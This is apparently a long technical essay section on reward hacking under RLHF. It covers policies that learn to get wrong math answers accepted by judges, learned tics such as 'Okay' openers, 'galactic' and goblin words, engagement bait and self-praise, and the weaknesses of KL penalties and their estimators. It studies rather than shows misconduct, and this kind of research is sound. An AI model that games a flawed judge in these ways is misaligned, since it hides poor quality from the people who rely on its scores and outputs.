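Training against a flawed judge doesn't always produce a recognizable phrase or format. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math. The judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer, and there was no planted bias. (An AI agent performed the computations and drafted the paper, and its single author checked the results.)

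The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy didn't improve. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers to test problems rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted wrong answers were fluent, ordinary solutions. In a sample of 220 of them, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Wang found no stock strings like those in the exposure experiment, and the accepted wrong answers were mostly shorter than the rejected ones.

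This is a counterexample to the idea that a policy always learns a surface habit first, but it fits the exposure argument fairly well. At the start of the run with the 3-billion-parameter judge, about 76% of the smaller policy's responses were wrong, and the judge accepted about 27% of those, or roughly 13 rewarded mistakes among the 64 responses in each step. A policy that had just learned to write plain math solutions would have produced far fewer stock phrases. But the comparison is loose, because mistakes on different problems don't form a single pattern that training can reinforce.

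The same difference may explain why judge quality mattered more here. With the smaller policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge ended up accepting about 98% of the errors it had initially rejected, while a 7-billion-parameter one ended up accepting 37%. A judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones is relevant when the exploits are wrong solutions, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the judge will accept a response with no solution.

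The policies had learned from training examples to put a special marker before the final number. In the two runs that paired the larger policy with a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, the share of responses with the marker fell to 0.2% and 29% as the policy switched to "The answer is", a common Llama style. All eight runs with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge kept the marker in at least 93% of responses. In one Llama-judge run, the judge accepted wrong answers more often in the new format than in the old one, which suggests that the judge also favored the format itself.

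The early gains also support the argument about widely shared changes, though here the change was useful. After 50 steps of training with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's random samples were 23 percentage points more accurate, but its accuracy when it always chose the most likely next token had hardly changed. It had mostly learned to sample its most likely answers more often, which helps on many problems at once. Learning to solve more problems was slower. When the reward came from correct answers instead of a judge, 150 steps raised the larger policy's accuracy on its most likely answers by 5.4 points and produced no clear gain for the smaller policy.

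Wang also measured KL, in nats per response, although the runs had no KL penalty. When the judge began to accept 30% of the errors it would initially have rejected, the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge had diverged by 5.0 to 7.3 nats, and the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge had diverged by 13.5 to 15.8 nats in the two runs with this measurement. These figures relate KL to the acceptance of wrong answers, not to the frequency of a surface feature. Zhang and colleagues report feature frequencies and KL coefficients but no measured KL, and Lyu and colleagues report pattern frequencies without KL. We therefore can't compare the minimum of 0.93 nats for bold in the iterative DPO run with that run's total KL.

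Even Wang's totals don't measure how much KL it took to fool the judge, because a policy also moves away from its starting distribution when it samples already likely answers more often. That change was well under way by the time the judge was accepting many more mistakes.

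## Features that appeared unplanned in training

An experimenter who plants a bias knows in advance which feature to count. In ordinary training, developers usually discover a feature by reading the model's outputs, and only then count how often it appeared.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

The counseling run that produced the "Okay" opener is one of two runs in which Baldo and colleagues used a reward model's score as the whole reward. Both runs trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had already been post-trained, for 200 steps of 512 responses each. In the counseling run, the policy wrote a counselor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model had been trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other run, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had been trained on people's choices between stories.

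To measure quality separately from the reward, the researchers scored checkpoints on two external benchmarks, each with an AI judge. MindEval rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. The reward kept rising in both runs, but the benchmark scores peaked and then fell.

| Run | Benchmark score at its peak | Average over steps 150 to 200 | Step 200 | Average reward over steps 150 to 200 |
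|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |

Two other judge models rated the same counseling conversations, and their scores also peaked and then fell, by 0.31 points for one judge and 0.54 for the other.

The researchers also tested checkpoints on held-out prompts. The figure of about 60% for "Okay" comes from 1,000 counseling conversations. On 971 story prompts, the final policy used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt asked for. The reward model didn't score the reasoning that the policy wrote before each story, but the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, still rose from 1% to 59%. GRPO reinforces the reasoning along with the response, so a phrase in the reasoning can spread because it leads to high-scoring stories or because it happens to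 accompany them.

Baldo and colleagues point out that opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but opening most replies that way is a problem. MindEval partly measures this, since one of its five criteria is whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. That score fell by 0.77 points from the peak. The other four, which cover matters such as clinical accuracy and the relationship with the patient, fell by 0.12 to 0.25 points. The first criterion therefore accounts for about half of the overall decline, and the other half came from the counseling itself.

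Other habits appeared alongside the "Okay" opener. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of 20 undesirable patterns the researchers had catalogued, and the average reply showed more than four. In one conversation, a patient described a moment of irritation with the words "Kinda took over". The final policy's reply began with "Okay", summarized the patient's week at length and offered three exercises in a bulleted list. The reward model may have scored the summary or the exercises highly, with "Okay" only leading into them. A paired-edit test would help to check this, but the researchers don't report one for "Okay".

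A judge might penalize a repeated opener if it had the earlier replies in its context. In another counseling run, the policy wrote up to four replies in the same conversation, with a language model playing the patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones in its context. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. Some of the same habits appeared, including several questions in one reply and questions that offered a choice of answers.

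### The least KL for these habits

The training loss in these runs included a KL term, but the researchers report no KL values, so the figures here are our own illustration. The earlier minimum of about 2.1 nats for "Okay" assumed that 1% of replies opened that way before training. If the share were 0.1%, the minimum would be 3.5 nats.

The speed of the change is weak evidence for the higher base rate. At 1%, the policy would write about five "Okay" replies per step at the start. At 0.1%, it would write one every two steps, or about 100 in the whole run if the rate stayed the same. The winning patterns in Lyu and colleagues' exposure experiment typically needed a few hundred rewards, but that experiment used a much smaller policy and a different kind of judge, so the comparison can't establish which base rate is right.

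The same calculation gives lower bounds for the other two habits. Raising mentions of r/WritingPrompts from 1% to 59% takes at least 2.0 nats. If "almost all" stories means 95%, raising the word "galactic" to that rate takes at least 4.2 nats from a base rate of 1%, or 6.4 nats from 0.1%. The bound is probably far too low for the stories, because they had collapsed to one theme. Setting every story in space changes the characters, places and plots as well as one word, whereas an opener can spread with much less change to the rest of the text.

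### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI described a similar habit in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces its models' growing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming at the time, but users and staff noticed a larger one with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt with instructions to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

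The playful prompt could explain part of this difference, so OpenAI also looked at the training rewards. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This is good evidence of a link between the words and the reward, although it doesn't show how large the bonus was. The two groups of outputs could also differ in other ways, because an answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful throughout. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but because it made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the habit the reward had caused.

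OpenAI also tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the Nerdy personality prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The best policy under the penalized objective would not mention goblins more often without the prompt, since doing so adds KL and gains no reward. But a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others.

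A KL penalty would do little to discourage this spread. Suppose one ordinary response in 1,000 mentions a goblin. A 175% increase brings that to 2.75 in 1,000, which takes only about 0.001 nats. (OpenAI published relative changes but no base rate, so the starting figure is an assumption.)

OpenAI describes a second route, through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples and the next model learns the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. If a fine-tuned model with such a habit then serves as the reference for reinforcement learning, the policy can keep the habit without adding any KL divergence.

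OpenAI writes that no falling evaluation score or jump in a training metric pointed to the problem. People noticed it. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the words in their check. OpenAI gives no KL figures, doesn't say whether KL was among the metrics, and reports no measurement of the effect on quality. It describes a single "little goblin" as possibly harmless or even charming.

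### Habits counted during training

A plot of a feature's frequency against measured KL would show how much divergence accompanies the feature, but the closest published results we know of track frequency over training steps or compare checkpoints. In an early example, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant with PPO at a KL coefficient of 0.05, using five reward models pretrained with different random seeds. They also trained one policy on the average of the five scores.

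With three of the five reward models, and with the average, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50%. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so there was no obvious preference for lists in the labels. The starting policy was trained on the preferred answers. If it also wrote lists 8% of the time, the increase requires a KL divergence of at least 0.61 nats.

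The same paper plots reward against KL separately from the list curves, using a larger reward model as an outside evaluator. Policies trained on a single reward model of the size used in the list experiment averaged 1.83 on this evaluator at a KL coefficient of 0.05, compared with 1.51 at 0.025 and 1.48 at 0.1. A developer choosing the coefficient by this score would have picked the one at which lists came to dominate the outputs. However, the evaluator was trained on the same preference data and may have shared the bias toward lists.

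Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, counted several features in a more recent setup. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, using a KL coefficient of 0.001. One version wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the other answered directly. The table shows how each feature changed from the supervised starting model to the trained policy on prompts from two chat benchmarks.

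| Habit | Change without reasoning | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Words per response | +166 | +170 |
| Bullets per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Closing offer to continue the conversation | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Praise for its own response | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

The closing offers are sentences such as "Would you like to hear about some ways to do this?", which the researchers call engagement bait. The researchers don't give the starting rates, but by Pinsker's inequality, a rise of 23.2 percentage points requires a KL divergence of at least 0.11 nats whatever the starting rate. If the policy began at 1%, the minimum is 0.57 nats.

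These policies improved on one benchmark and got worse on another. On WildBench, a chat benchmark scored from −100 to 100, the version without reasoning rose from −10.6 to 33.2 and the version with reasoning from −1.6 to 38.1. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the version without reasoning fell from 50.5% to 36.8% and the version with reasoning from 56.0% to 36.4%. The researchers attribute this drop to the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response obeys such instructions.

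People also compared the two trained versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the one with reasoning on 62% of 50 prompts, even though training had increased self-praise and closing offers more in that version than in the other. With so few prompts, this is weak evidence that it was better, but it suggests that the self-praise and closing offers didn't outweigh everything else in the responses.

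Bhaskar and colleagues also deliberately added a bonus of 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of reward, to any response containing "absolutely". This experiment gives the clearest record of how a single word spread. The next table adds our calculation of the minimum KL divergence for each rate.

| Step | Rate without reasoning | Least KL (nats) | Rate with reasoning | Least KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
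| 0 | 3% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 40 | 3% | 0 | 15% | 0.28 |
| 70 | 19% | 0.20 | 96% | 4.25 |
| 100 | 95% | 3.13 | 96% | 4.25 |

Without reasoning, almost one response in five contained the word, and its minimum KL was still only 0.2 nats. At a coefficient of 0.001, even 4.25 nats add a penalty of about 0.004, which is negligible compared with the bonus.

The version with reasoning picked up the word sooner, although it started with a third as many examples. If exposure alone determined the speed, it would have picked up the word later. But Lyu and colleagues used exposure to rank patterns within one policy, and two policies can learn at different speeds from the same number of rewards. Each version also had only one run.

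### Comparisons of finished models

Training can also remove a feature. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares the style of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model before training and after training with each of three methods, on a benchmark of varied writing. Before training, 81.3% of responses used bold. Afterward, 0.5%, 39.9% or 88.2% did, depending on the method. By the two-outcome formula, these changes require a KL divergence of at least 1.64, 0.42 and 0.02 nats, respectively. The paper gives these rates only for the start and end of training, so they don't show when bold disappeared or whether the reward penalized it.

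Other stylistic habits may exist before reinforcement learning begins, so a reward model is not necessarily the cause of every tic. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measures 24 stylistic features in four pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Overall stylistic divergence was statistically indistinguishable between the two models in each pair, and the paper attributes the divergence to pretraining, which amplifies patterns that are already common. But a test that combines 24 features over four pairs could easily miss a large change in one of them, such as an opener.

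The em dash is probably the best-known supposed sign of AI writing, but the evidence for it is weaker than for any of the habits above. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five companies for essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so the highest rate was well above that of any of these models.

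Freeburg proposes that models trained on markdown learn to mark boundaries with dashes, and that human feedback then strengthens or suppresses the habit. When told to avoid markdown, the models dropped nearly all headers, bullets and bold text, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words. This fits the proposal, although a model could also keep the dashes because they are ordinary punctuation and the instruction didn't mention them.

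The comparison can't isolate the effect of a reward, because the companies' models differ in pretraining data and size as well as in later training. Freeburg didn't observe a training run or test a reward model. In the one comparison of a base model with its tuned version, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words to none. Companies also adjust such habits on purpose. Freeburg cites a public statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had responded to users' preferences by changing how often ChatGPT used em dashes.

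### Reward, frequency, quality and KL in each case

The KL minimums below are our calculations from the two-outcome formula. The "absolutely" runs are included for comparison, although the researchers planted that bonus.

| Case | Reward | Frequency | Quality | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" in counseling replies | Total score rose; bonus for the word unknown | Almost none to about 60% | Benchmark score peaked, then fell | No values reported; at least 2.1 nats from 1%, or 3.5 from 0.1% |
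| "Galactic" in stories | Total score rose; bonus for the word unknown | Almost all stories by the end | Benchmark score peaked, then fell | No values reported; at least 4.2 nats from 1% to 95% |
| "Goblin" in ChatGPT | Higher for creature words in 76.2% of datasets; size unknown | Up 175% after GPT-5.1 | No measurement | No values reported |
| List format in 2023 | Bonus unknown | Roughly 50%, against 8% in the preference data | Outside score was highest at the same KL coefficient for single reward models | Measured separately from list frequency; at least 0.61 nats from 8% |
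| Closing offers to continue | Bonus unknown | Up 18 to 23 points | Chat scores rose; instruction-following fell | Coefficient of 0.001; at least 0.11 nats for the larger rise |
| "Absolutely", with a planted bonus | Half a standard deviation | 3% to 95%, and 1% to 96% | No measurement for these runs | Coefficient of 0.001; at least 3.1 and 4.3 nats |
| Em dashes | No reward tested | 0 to 10.6 per 1,000 words across models | No measurement | No measurement |

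## Why total KL misses these features

Few of these runs have a published KL curve. A curve would have shown how far each policy moved from its reference model, but not whether the policy was learning a feature the judge favored, because very different changes can produce the same KL.

### One number for every kind of change

KL depends on how improbable a change was under the reference model, regardless of whether the change is good or bad. Suppose the reference model answers a medical question with the correct dose 5% of the time and with a common wrong dose 20% of the time. Always giving the correct dose requires a KL of 3.00 nats, compared with 1.61 for always giving the wrong one, so the penalty is larger for the correction than for the mistake.

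Gao and colleagues note that a policy can also change in ways that increase KL without raising its score from either the judge or the gold model. For example, if the reference model uses British spelling in 1% of its replies, always using it adds 4.61 nats without changing the quality of the answers.

Total KL also combines wanted and unwanted changes, so it can be the same for two runs that differ in quality. Suppose two runs both end at 8 nats, and quality is normally distributed under the reference model and independent of style. In the first run, all the KL comes from quality, and the average answer improves by 4 standard deviations. The second run opens 60% of its replies with "Okay" (2.09 nats) and puts a header in every reply (3.00 nats if the base rate was 5%). That leaves 2.91 nats for quality, an improvement of 2.4 standard deviations.

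Averaging also makes these features harder to see. Suppose one prompt in 100 is a request for a condolence note, and the policy starts putting headers in all of these notes, which adds 3 nats of KL per note. The average over all prompts rises by only 0.03 nats. Reporting KL per token makes the change look smaller still. Three nats in a 500-token response is 0.006 nats per token, even if all three come from a single choice. At that length, Ziegler and colleagues' whole target of 6 nats would be only 0.012 nats per token.

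Changes in response length can also make the average KL per token misleading. Suppose headers already add 3 nats of KL to a policy's responses, and the responses then grow from 250 to 500 tokens with little further KL. The average falls from 0.012 to about 0.006 nats per token, so the policy seems to be returning to the reference model even though its responses have only become longer.

### Estimating KL from samples

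Nobody can add up the log ratios of every possible response, so trainers estimate KL from the responses they sample. Three common formulas go by the names k1, k2 and k3, as Hu (2025), in *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods*, explains. With r for the reference model's probability of the sampled text divided by the policy's, they are

k1 = −ln r

k2 = (ln r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The first is the ordinary log ratio. It is correct on average, but a small batch can produce a negative estimate even though KL is never negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes k2 as a less noisy substitute that he had used in his own code. k2 is never negative, but it is biased. The third, k3, adds r − 1 to the log ratio and is also never negative. If the policy can still produce everything the reference model can, the added term averages zero and k3 is unbiased.

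The "Okay" example shows how they differ. The true KL for a rise from 1% to 60% is 2.09 nats.

| Estimator | Reply with "Okay" | Reply without | Average | Standard deviation per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 4.09 | −0.91 | 2.09 | 2.45 |
| k2 | 8.38 | 0.41 | 5.19 | 3.90 |
| k3 | 3.11 | 0.57 | 2.09 | 1.25 |

The k2 estimate is about two and a half times too high, because the formula is accurate only when the two models give the sampled text similar probabilities. The k3 estimate is right on average and half as noisy as k1.

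But k3 becomes unreliable once a habit is nearly universal. Suppose the share of replies that open with a header rises from 5% to 99.9%, a KL divergence of 2.98 nats. k3 is 2.04 for a reply with a header and 942 for a reply without one. In a batch of 512 replies, there is a 60% chance that every reply has a header, and the k3 estimate is then 2.04 nats, almost a nat too low. If exactly one reply lacks a header, the estimate is 3.88 nats.

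In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found the same kind of instability in a real model. They used DPO to train a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The table shows the average KL estimate and its standard deviation.

| Estimator | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
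|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact next-token KL | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The standard deviation of k3 was about 16 times that of k1. The researchers trace this to negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the trained model almost never did. These reviews correspond to the replies without headers. The researchers attribute the low average to numerical problems in computing r − 1. They applied k3 to whole responses. Ratios for single tokens are usually less extreme, but the header example would give the same result either way because the whole change is at one token.

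Their own estimator, in the last row, takes the KL between the two models' full next-token distributions, which the models already compute, at each position in a sampled response, instead of using only the token the policy chose. By the chain rule, the sum over positions equals the total KL on average. It is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. In the "Okay" example, it would give exactly 2.09 nats from a single reply.

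If the errors on different prompts are independent, a standard deviation of 0.16 nats for the mean over 512 prompts implies about 3.6 nats for a single response. A handful of responses is therefore too few to estimate KL well, but a batch of several hundred can detect a rise of one nat. At that batch size, a bigger problem than noise is that even an exact total doesn't identify the change that caused it.

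The samples also have to come from the policy being scored. According to PyTorch's documentation for a per-token version of k3, the estimate is unbiased only under that condition. For efficiency, trainers often use responses from a slightly older copy of the policy. Without a correction for this mismatch, the average is still positive but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

### When the reference model has the habit

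A policy can keep a habit its reference model already has, perhaps one learned from an earlier model's outputs, without adding any KL. Making the habit more common adds little. If the reference opens 60% of its replies with "Okay", raising the share to 95% adds only 0.33 nats.

Updating the reference during training has a similar effect. This would happen if "Okay" spread from 1% to 60% over three rounds and the current policy became the new reference after each round, as in iterative DPO.

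| Round | Rate before | Rate after | KL from that round's reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 22% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 22% | 60% | 0.33 |

The logged KL divergence never exceeds 0.33 nats, and the sum is only 0.55 nats, but the final policy's KL divergence from the original model is 2.09 nats. A developer who keeps a copy of the original model can log that figure too.

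The updates also weaken the penalty. In each round, the best policy multiplies the feature's odds by exp(Δ/β). Three rounds with the same judge multiply them by exp(3Δ/β), the same as a single round with β cut to a third. In the table, each step needs a bonus of only 1.67β, whereas a single round from the original reference would need 5β.

Training in rounds can still improve a model if the judge improves between rounds. Gao and colleagues analyze a process in which developers periodically collect fresh human feedback and train a new reward model. They assume that a and b in their reinforcement-learning formula stay the same from round to round and that √KL adds up across rounds. Under these assumptions, splitting a total √KL distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·ln k.

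They didn't test these assumptions. The benefit comes only from reducing the part of the decline that b measures. If labelers keep preferring headers, each new reward model will probably learn the same bonus.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL

Kwa and colleagues describe a more extreme way a KL penalty can fail, which they call catastrophic Goodhart after Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it). They treat the judge's score as the sum of a response's true value and an error. How much score a policy can gain for a given KL then depends on how common extreme scores are under the reference model.

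A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. For example, suppose that for every t above 1, a share 1/t³ of the reference model's responses score above t points. A policy can raise the share scoring above 100 from one in a million to one in 100. This adds about 1.5 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference model.

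The policy can gain the same 1.5 points with less KL by favoring responses with even higher scores. Raising the share of responses scoring above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 adds 1.5 points and takes only 0.0017 nats. Raising that share to one in 100 adds about 150 points and takes 0.22 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when scores are heavy-tailed, for any target average score and any KL above zero, some policy achieves that score at that KL. They extend the result to language models by constructing a policy that generates the reweighted responses token by token.

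Some of these policies are no more useful than the reference model. If the true value is light-tailed, it can't improve much when KL is close to zero, so almost all of the gain in the judge's score must come from the judge's error.

With a light-tailed score, the largest possible gain approaches zero as the KL does. For a normally distributed score with a standard deviation of one point, that gain is √(2·KL), or about 0.06 points at 0.0017 nats.

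To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers measured the score distributions of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were the small model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. An outlier made Starling's scores on random strings harder to classify, but this matters less because a sensible starting policy would not write random tokens. The search for a high-scoring string, described earlier, also found no extremely high scores.

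These measurements suggest that the judges' errors are light-tailed too, although the researchers could observe only the total score. Sampling also can't rule out extreme scores on responses much rarer than one in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues expect that future rewards may be heavier-tailed, because many real-world quantities, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

### A header is a bounded error

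A header bonus belongs to the light-tailed case. If the judge adds Δ points for a header and the policy raises the share of replies with a header from p to q, the average score rises by Δ(q − p). This gain can never exceed Δ, and by Pinsker's inequality it goes to zero as KL does. At a KL of 0.0017 nats, the gain is at most 3% of Δ.

That guarantee is of little use at ordinary KL limits. Raising headers from 5% of replies to all of them takes three nats and increases the average reward by 95% of the header bonus. The theorem about light tails rules out a large gain near zero KL but allows a complete change of style at a few nats.

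A header habit is also easier to spot in outputs than a heavy-tailed exploit. In the heavy-tailed example with 0.0017 nats, 9,999 of every 10,000 responses would score below 10,000, and a reader might never see an exploit. A header habit is visible in a small sample even when it doesn't show up in the KL curve. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but this remedy doesn't address the header habit, because a header's bonus is already bounded.

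They also prove a more encouraging result. If the judge's error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, the true value has no upper limit, and scores are continuously distributed, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls toward zero. The earlier example of normally distributed quality with an independent header bonus meets these conditions, so its answers improve on average, but its optimal policy still used the feature in over 99.9% of responses.

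Independence is also a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge whose error averages zero at every level of quality but is larger for middling responses than for very good or very bad ones. Strong selection on this judge's scores favors middling responses with large positive errors, because the very best responses don't get errors that large. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared light-tailed, yet other researchers saw quality fall during training. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence of this kind explains the decline.

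### Quality against the square root of KL

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of that decline, using GPT-3-era models. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, the gold reward model had 6 billion, and the reward models that served as judges ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. The researchers plotted scores against d, the square root of KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance.

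For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), with a and b fitted separately from the reinforcement learning values. This curve rises to a peak at d = a/(2b) and then falls. The researchers chose the formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment that went to 10 nats. Larger judges had smaller values of b, so quality declined more slowly. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for the one with 1.2 billion.

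One of their riddles shows what the decline can look like. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the judge chose "A sponge". From 100, it chose an answer about a tornado. The judge's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The usual formula gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats for the first selection and 3.6 nats for the second. From 30,000 answers, the judge chose one about potholes that the gold model rated above the sponge, so the smooth curve appears only after averaging over many questions.

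The researchers warned against comparing methods by KL because PPO's total KL was much higher than best-of-n's. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When they plotted the gold score against the judge's score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty raised the judge's score at a given KL but didn't improve the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. Their result comes from one combination of policy and judge. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, but he gives no measurements for this claim.

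Scoring with a gold model doesn't reveal every habit. The smaller reward models were trained on its choices, so if it favored headers, they probably did too, and using more headers would raise a policy's score on both. Lambert describes a related experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. This comparison reveals errors specific to one half of the data, but it would miss a bonus for lists that both halves support, because adding lists would raise both scores.

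### Later work on the same curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Its typical error is half that of a quadratic curve in KL, although a quadratic in √KL fits about as well. Since GPT-4 favors bold text and lists, these win rates may also reflect a policy's formatting.

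The amount of preference data also matters. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts (about 8 nats of KL divergence) and recorded the highest gold score each judge reached.

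That peak rose roughly in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest judge with best-of-n, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A formula using ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. The researchers didn't train a policy, but the trend held when they randomized the labels, which changed about a third of them, and when they reweighted responses by exp(r/β) instead of selecting the best.

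Their theory gives a rule for the KL budget. If K is the budget and the true scores have standard deviation σ, the gain can't exceed

σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p here is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. KL beyond roughly ln(pM) can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 6.2 nats to the useful budget.

This is a reasonable guide to how much optimization a judge can support, but it doesn't protect against headers. The theory gives every response its own independent true score, so it leaves out the case where a judge overrates thousands of responses for the same reason. The extra 6.2 nats would be enough to add a feature with a base rate of one in 500 to every response.

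### What a KL penalty can do

KL penalties are good at preventing text that the reference model would almost never write. Manning's summary of the regularization chapter in Lambert's textbook lists common failures of unrestrained training, including repeated text, sudden changes of language and too many special characters. Most of these are very improbable under a competent reference model, and their KL grows with every strange token. Even with a modest β, the penalty can exceed any reward they gain.

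A penalty can also suppress a low-KL feature if β is large enough. By the odds formula, the feature's odds grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β). To keep a feature with a base rate of 5% from exceeding 10%, this factor must be at most 2.11, so β must be at least Δ/0.75. The next table is again based on the assumption that quality is independent of the feature and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, so the optimal policy improves quality by 1/β points.

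| Bonus Δ (points) | Feature's rate at β = 0.25 | β that holds it to 10% | Quality gain at that β (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.5% | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 74% | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 99% | 2.7 | 0.37 |

At β = 0.25, quality improves by 4 points regardless of the bonus. Holding back a feature with a bonus of 0.2 points gives up only 0.3 of those points. Holding back one with a bonus of 2 points gives up more than nine-tenths of the improvement, because the penalty restricts good changes as well as headers. These figures describe the optimum, and a run that stops early may have a smaller quality improvement and fewer headers.

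Many recent runs use penalties far below these levels, so the habits their models learn don't show that a strong penalty would fail. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment with "absolutely", the bonus for the word was half a standard deviation of the reward. With rewards rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, limiting the word's rise to 10%, from a base rate of 3%, would require a β of about 0.39, but the run used 0.001. In the same idealized model, quality could still improve by about 2.6 standard deviations with the larger β.

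How well a KL penalty works also depends on how the KL is estimated. Amini and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write positive reviews, estimating the gradient of the KL term with either k1 or their own estimator. Over five runs each, the k1 runs varied much more in both reward and KL. They also trained 18 models with each method at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% used the new estimator. These results show tighter control of KL, but they don't show whether the writing improved, because the reward was a sentiment classifier's score and nobody rated the reviews.

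*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that policies with smaller KL budgets rely more heavily on simple features such as length. Similarly, in the earlier example with quality and a favored feature, a stronger penalty makes the feature less common but increases its share of the remaining change from the reference model.

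## Measures and penalties aimed at the feature

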